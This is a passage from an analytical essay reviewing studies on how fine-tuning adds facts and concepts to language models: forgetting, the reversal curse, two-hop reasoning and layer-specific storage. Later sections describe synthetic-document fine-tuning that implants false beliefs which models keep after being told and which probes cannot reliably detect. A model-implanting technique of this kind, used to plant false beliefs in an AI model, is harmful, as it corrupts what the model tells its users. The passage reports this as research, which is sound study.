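Sceptics also point to how poorly language models learn new facts from fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on facts it didn't know learns them slowly, gets worse at facts it did know, and often can't reason with the new ones. These observations are mostly sound. Sceptics infer that if fine-tuning can barely add a fact, it is unlikely to add a whole concept, so a fine-tuned model that seems to have learned a latent variable must be drawing on pretraining. This inference is much weaker than the observations, because a new fact usually connects things for which the model already has concepts.

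### Slow learning and lost knowledge

The best-known evidence comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2, a Google model now several generations old, and questions about 12 kinds of relation, such as where a place is. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right.

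They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and leaving out the unknown ones made almost no difference to the test score. After 50 passes, it had learned everything in the training data, and the unknown examples had become harmful. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% when the researchers stopped training early and 25.8% after 50 passes. A linear formula predicted the test scores well (R² = 0.86):

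accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U.

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact hurt about as much as learning a known one helped. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it more efficiently.

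The difference in speed is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning can create new concepts. Only the format of the question and answer is new in a known example, while an unknown example also contains a new fact. Unknown examples should therefore take longer to learn whether or not fine-tuning can create concepts.

The loss of old knowledge needs a separate explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on other facts they had known before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy held steady when the researchers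 left out the unknown facts, so those facts, rather than fine-tuning alone, caused the loss.

Most of the loss of old facts was avoidable. In self-distillation, the researchers penalised the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy. The model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty, but lost only about 2 points on the old ones. Training only the attention weights also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

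To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million new places lowered its accuracy on old facts by 39 points when the names resembled real ones, but by at most 4 points when they were random identifiers.

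| Invented names | Similarity to real cities before fine-tuning | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Suppose each place has a vector k, each country has a vector u, and the network scores a country for a place with uᵀWk, where W is a single matrix that holds all the facts. A training step of size η on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country y for Milan by

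η · ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩,

where ū is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. If it is large, learning about Bergadena pushes Milan towards Greece too. Over many new facts, the expected damage depends on the number of facts times their average squared overlap with the old one, so ten times the overlap does as much harm as a hundred times as many facts.

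Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning on new facts can change how a model retrieves facts it already knows. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a birth year, and taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about some of them before fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute was new, the model's accuracy on that attribute for the people it already knew fell by more than half. Accuracy fell less when the fine-tuning data included some known examples of the same attribute. After learning new facts, the model paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Training on a small amount of known data at the end restored much of that attention and reduced the errors. That data didn't include the test facts, so the model must still have stored many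 of the facts it had been getting wrong.

Training on new facts can also teach a model to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) removed claims from a fine-tuning dataset if the base model could not reliably recall them. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's factuality score from 34.1 to 76.4 on a test that asks for short biographies. But the score treats a refusal as fully correct, and the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. It made half as many claims, and the share supported by evidence rose from 36% to 56%. Becker and colleagues call fine-tuning a poor way to add new knowledge. Their experiment shows that training on unfamiliar claims makes a model less cautious, but it doesn't test how well the model could have learned those claims.

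### Why a fact is not a concept

One of the facts missing from PaLM 2 was that Benedict is in Hubbard County. Its wrong answers included Louisiana and New Mexico, so it evidently represented Benedict as a place and the answer as a larger place. It lacked a link between the two names. If the model fails to learn that link, or forgets it, that is evidence about storage or retrieval, but not about whether fine-tuning can form a variable that the model lacked.

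The argument from poor fact learning also undermines the view it is meant to support, that fine-tuning can only point to old concepts. To point "City 50337" to Paris, fine-tuning must link a name to a concept, and pretraining supplied neither that link nor the one between Benedict and Hubbard County. If fine-tuning were too weak to add such links, it could not point to old concepts either. Kaplan and colleagues' results with identifiers, which look rather like codenames, suggest that fine-tuning can add enormous numbers of these links with little harm.

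Isolated facts are also unusually hard to compress. If each of 8,000 invented places is assigned one of 200 countries at random, storing the assignments takes log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits per place, or about 61,000 bits in total, and learning one doesn't help with the next. Storing a score for alloys based on 12 random weights, each with 200 possible values, takes about 92 bits, and every training example carries information about the same 12 weights. Gradient descent could therefore be slow at memorising facts but fairly quick at forming a variable that explains thousands of examples. Conversely, a model could store a million links between identifiers and countries without forming a new concept.

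Tests of how a model uses a new fact are more relevant, because a model can normally use a concept in many ways. If a fine-tuned model can use a new fact to answer only one kind of question, it may have stored the words without connecting them to the concepts they stand for.

### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each. Some statements gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For these, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For statements that gave the name first, prompting with the description didn't make the right name detectably more likely than a random one. The models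 could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

Models can also fail to reverse facts they learned in pretraining, so this failure doesn't show that fine-tuning stored a one-way association and never formed a concept of Hawthorne. Nor does it show that fine-tuning differs from pretraining in this respect. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. It could not identify Tom Cruise as the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, though it certainly had a concept of him. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, and that also training models on reversed text reduced it.

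*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) connects the curse to concepts more directly. Wang and Sun trained transformers from scratch on facts about two groups of entities. The training data stated each fact in both directions for one group and in only one direction for the other. When each entity had its own vector, the models could usually supply the missing direction, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. Transformers can therefore learn to reverse facts if they receive ready-made concepts. A language model instead receives names and has to build its representations of people from pieces of those names.

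Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why this causes trouble. A model may represent Hawthorne one way in its early layers, when it reads the name, and another way in its late layers, when it is about to produce the name, without connecting the two. Similar names may also mix during learning. Suppose two concepts a and b come from the same weights through activation patterns α and β. One step of gradient descent on a loss L then changes a by

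−η‖α‖²·∂L/∂a − η(α·β)·∂L/∂b.

The second term is an update meant for b that also changes a, and it grows with the overlap between the two patterns. It has the same form as the term that pushed Milan towards Greece, but here it disturbs the entity's representation instead of its link to an answer. This is better evidence about concepts than the reversal curse alone, because it suggests that a model can have two partly separate representations of one person. This limit applies to transformers in general, so it doesn't favour pretraining over fine-tuning.

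The curse also seems weaker when a fact belongs to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, took a hierarchy of 110 real categories, replaced its words with nonsense and described it in 2,200 short articles. After fine-tuning on the articles, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, reversed some of the relations better than chance. The researchers think related facts may have given the model another way to reach the answer. The model did better on reversals, and on deductions that combined two facts, when the articles were in the prompt instead. Fine-tuning did as well as prompting, and in many cases better, once the researchers had a model draw inferences from the articles and added these to the training data. Categories that the articles mentioned only once, to say which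 larger category they belonged to, remained hard.

In *Connecting the Dots*, by contrast, fine-tuning worked better than prompting. This is probably because GPT-3.5 had to infer latent variables from many examples, whereas the articles in Lampinen and colleagues' study stated the relevant facts, so a model could find them in its prompt and combine them. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could also invert the functions it had learned. The weaknesses of fine-tuning on stated facts may therefore not apply to latent variables, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

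### Combining two facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested whether models could combine new facts without writing out any steps. Fine-tuning taught models, including GPT-4o, pairs of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled each fact and could work out where Russ's spouse was born if they reasoned in writing. When asked to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even when the first fact was stored in earlier layers than the second. They sometimes succeeded without written reasoning when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt.

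Results improved when pretraining had supplied the second fact. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that invented people liked certain real things, such as the programming language Scala, then asked who created a person's favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly, compared with about 65% when the question named the real thing. The food questions about City 50337 had the same structure. The improvement fits the pointing view, because Scala already had readouts when fine-tuning began, whereas Hay had only what fine-tuning supplied. But the model answered correctly less than a third as often when it had to reach the old readouts through the new link as when the question named the thing.

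One reason is that the new fact may be stored in the wrong place in the network. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models real biomedical and academic facts that they hadn't known. The models memorised at least 97% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that chained two of them together. The researchers then copied the model's own activation for the first item in a question from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose 2.2 to 6.2 times, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 12% to 50% on the biomedical facts. These figures are upper limits because the researchers chose the layers by their results. But copying added no information, so the model must already have stored much of what it needed.

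Dai and colleagues also tracked the effect of copying the activation during training. At first, copying helped only between certain layers. With more training, it worked between more layers, and in successful cases the model eventually no longer needed it. In other cases the spread stopped early, probably because the model already gave the trained answer correctly, which left almost no error to drive further change. Longer training can therefore make a fact more usable, as it did for the preferences Qwen3 learned to report, but it doesn't always do so.

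Fine-tuning can also store a new fact in a form that the model can't easily use to answer related questions. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) edited facts such as a person's citizenship and then asked questions that depended on them, such as who was head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stated the new facts almost perfectly but answered only 30% of these questions, compared with 54% for similar questions about its original facts. Shi also compared the model's activation at a phrase such as "the country she is a citizen of" with its activations when it read the names of the old and new countries. In a late layer, the phrase's activation was closer to that of the new country in 23% of cases before fine-tuning and only 38% afterwards, so in most cases the model had learned to name the new country without learning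 to represent the phrase as that country.

Shi tested this by replacing the activation at the phrase with the one the original model had when it read "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On one form of the questions, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Shi then added a term to the training loss,

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the activation at the phrase and e is the original model's activation when it reads the new country's name. Training with this term raised accuracy on the full test from 30% to 71%. On the questions about invented people and real things, Llama 3 8B went from 17% to 49%.

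This result is a problem for the simple pointing view. The model already had the concept of Japan, with all its readouts, and training even used its name, but ordinary fine-tuning usually didn't connect the phrase to it. Fine-tuning doesn't use an old concept just because one is available. The result doesn't support the view that fine-tuning constructs new concepts either, since the successful method worked by connecting the phrase to the old concept.

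Locations may have succeeded as often as it did because its training data never used the name Paris. A model trained on "City 50337 is Paris" can get the loss close to zero by learning to say one word, but a model trained on distances has to learn something about the city's position, which its old representation of Paris contains. Researchers could test this by teaching a model one codename by direct statement and another only through distances. If the second codename's activations were closer to those for its city's real name, and the model answered more questions about that city's food, the indirect training would have connected the codename to the city better. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

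Other work on small models also suggests that to combine facts about an entity, a model needs to represent it consistently wherever it appears. Zhang and colleagues found that transformers combined facts reliably when their representations were consistent. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) produced this ability by adding training examples that mapped each intermediate item, the one linking two facts, to itself. Without these examples, the network could fit the two facts using unrelated features for the same item.

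### Learning to draw new implications

A model's recall of a fact is weak evidence of which inferences it can draw from that fact. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model, on two kinds of invented fact. After training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model had to name the language people in John Doe's city speak. After training on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", it had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. They scored the rank of the right answer among the possible ones, where 0 is best and an untrained model averages a little over 9.

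They then froze some of the layers during fine-tuning. With the first 24 layers frozen, the average rank was 6.5 on the language questions and 0.5 on the temple questions. With the last 8 frozen, it was 0.1 on the language questions and 6.6 on the temple questions. The model recalled the original facts perfectly both times. So the model could store the same fact in different layers, and which layers stored it determined which old knowledge the model could combine with it.

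Feng and colleagues propose that models learn to draw such inferences when they are trained on a consequence of a fact they have already learned. Using the stored fact helps predict the consequence, so gradient descent strengthens the parts of the model that use it. To test this, they gave each city a random animal and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe dax Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained the model on such facts and their consequences in different orders, then trained it on "dax" facts about new people.

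The model could infer the new people's animals when the earlier training had mixed facts and consequences or put the facts first. It did much worse when the consequences came first, although it had learned the same sentences. So the order of the data affected whether the model formed a reusable rule or mostly memorised the answers.

The researchers also isolated the rule in the weights. They trained one copy of the model on facts and then on their consequences, and recorded how the second stage changed the weights. They trained another copy on facts that assigned the same people to other cities, and added the recorded change to its weights. The average rank of the right animals for the new assignments improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, they added the weight change from a model trained only on the consequences, which gave a rank of 8.38. The successful change must therefore have contained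 a largely general way of getting from a person's city to an animal. It also carried over some of the original answers, so the model had memorised part of the data.

This is the best evidence from research on facts that later training can build something the model lacked. Pretraining could not have supplied a readout from Tokyo to an arbitrarily chosen tiger. But the readout used an existing variable, since the model already had concepts of Tokyo and tigers. Huang and colleagues' models similarly learned arbitrary rules linking countries to programming languages. These experiments show that fine-tuning can supply a missing readout, which makes it more plausible that fine-tuning can construct a concept, but a constructed concept would also need a new variable for the readout to use.

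### Teaching facts more thoroughly

Models learn facts much better when fine-tuned on richer data. Gekhman and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on one question and answer per fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where a chosen fact is true. For each of 24 false facts, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

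A model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F used the higher temperature when it wrote code for an oven, and accounted for it when it estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. For most kinds of fact, the models largely kept the new belief when told that their training had included something false, and probes could not reliably distinguish the belief from real knowledge. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, were less robust, and probes could distinguish them from real knowledge. The variety of the documents mattered a great deal, since models trained on paraphrases of the same description generalised less well.

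Poor results with short question-and-answer pairs are therefore partly due to poor training data. But the synthetic documents also spelled out background and consequences, so the models had less to infer than in the two-hop experiments. Most of these facts also didn't require a new concept. The models already had concepts of cakes, ovens and temperatures, and only had to set an existing variable to a new value. The success with synthetic documents is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning can't teach facts well, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning can construct variables.

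A newer method separates acting on a fact from storing it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact given in a marked part of each prompt. They then put a fact the model had never seen in the same place. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on such facts without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers to simple questions. The share rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The weights contained nothing about the new facts, so fine-tuning must have taught the model a general way to treat whatever appeared in the marked part as its own knowledge. A model's natural use of a fact is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning stored the fact, and weaker evidence that it formed a concept.

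Sutradhar and Roger also found that training a separate model on documents about each fact made the models much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral called orrenite. The method with many facts in the prompt preserved most of this ability. Thorough training can therefore fix a model's poor learning of a fact and still disturb its other knowledge, which is a reason to treat the two problems separately.

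### Memorising and forming a variable

None of these experiments directly compares learning facts with forming a variable. Researchers could do this by adding a control to the alloy task that uses the same alloys and ingredients but replaces the hidden formula's scores with random ones. Both versions should have the same range of scores and the same number of training examples. The names should be random identifiers, to limit interference with what the model already knows about real metals.

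If the model learned the formula's scores much faster than the random ones and could score new alloys, its slowness with facts would be mainly a problem of memorising. If it learned both equally slowly and failed on new alloys, fine-tuning would also have failed to find the variable, which would support the sceptics. To check that the formula was learnable, the researchers would also need to train a small network on it from scratch. If the fine-tuned model succeeded, they would still need to run the frozen-model test.
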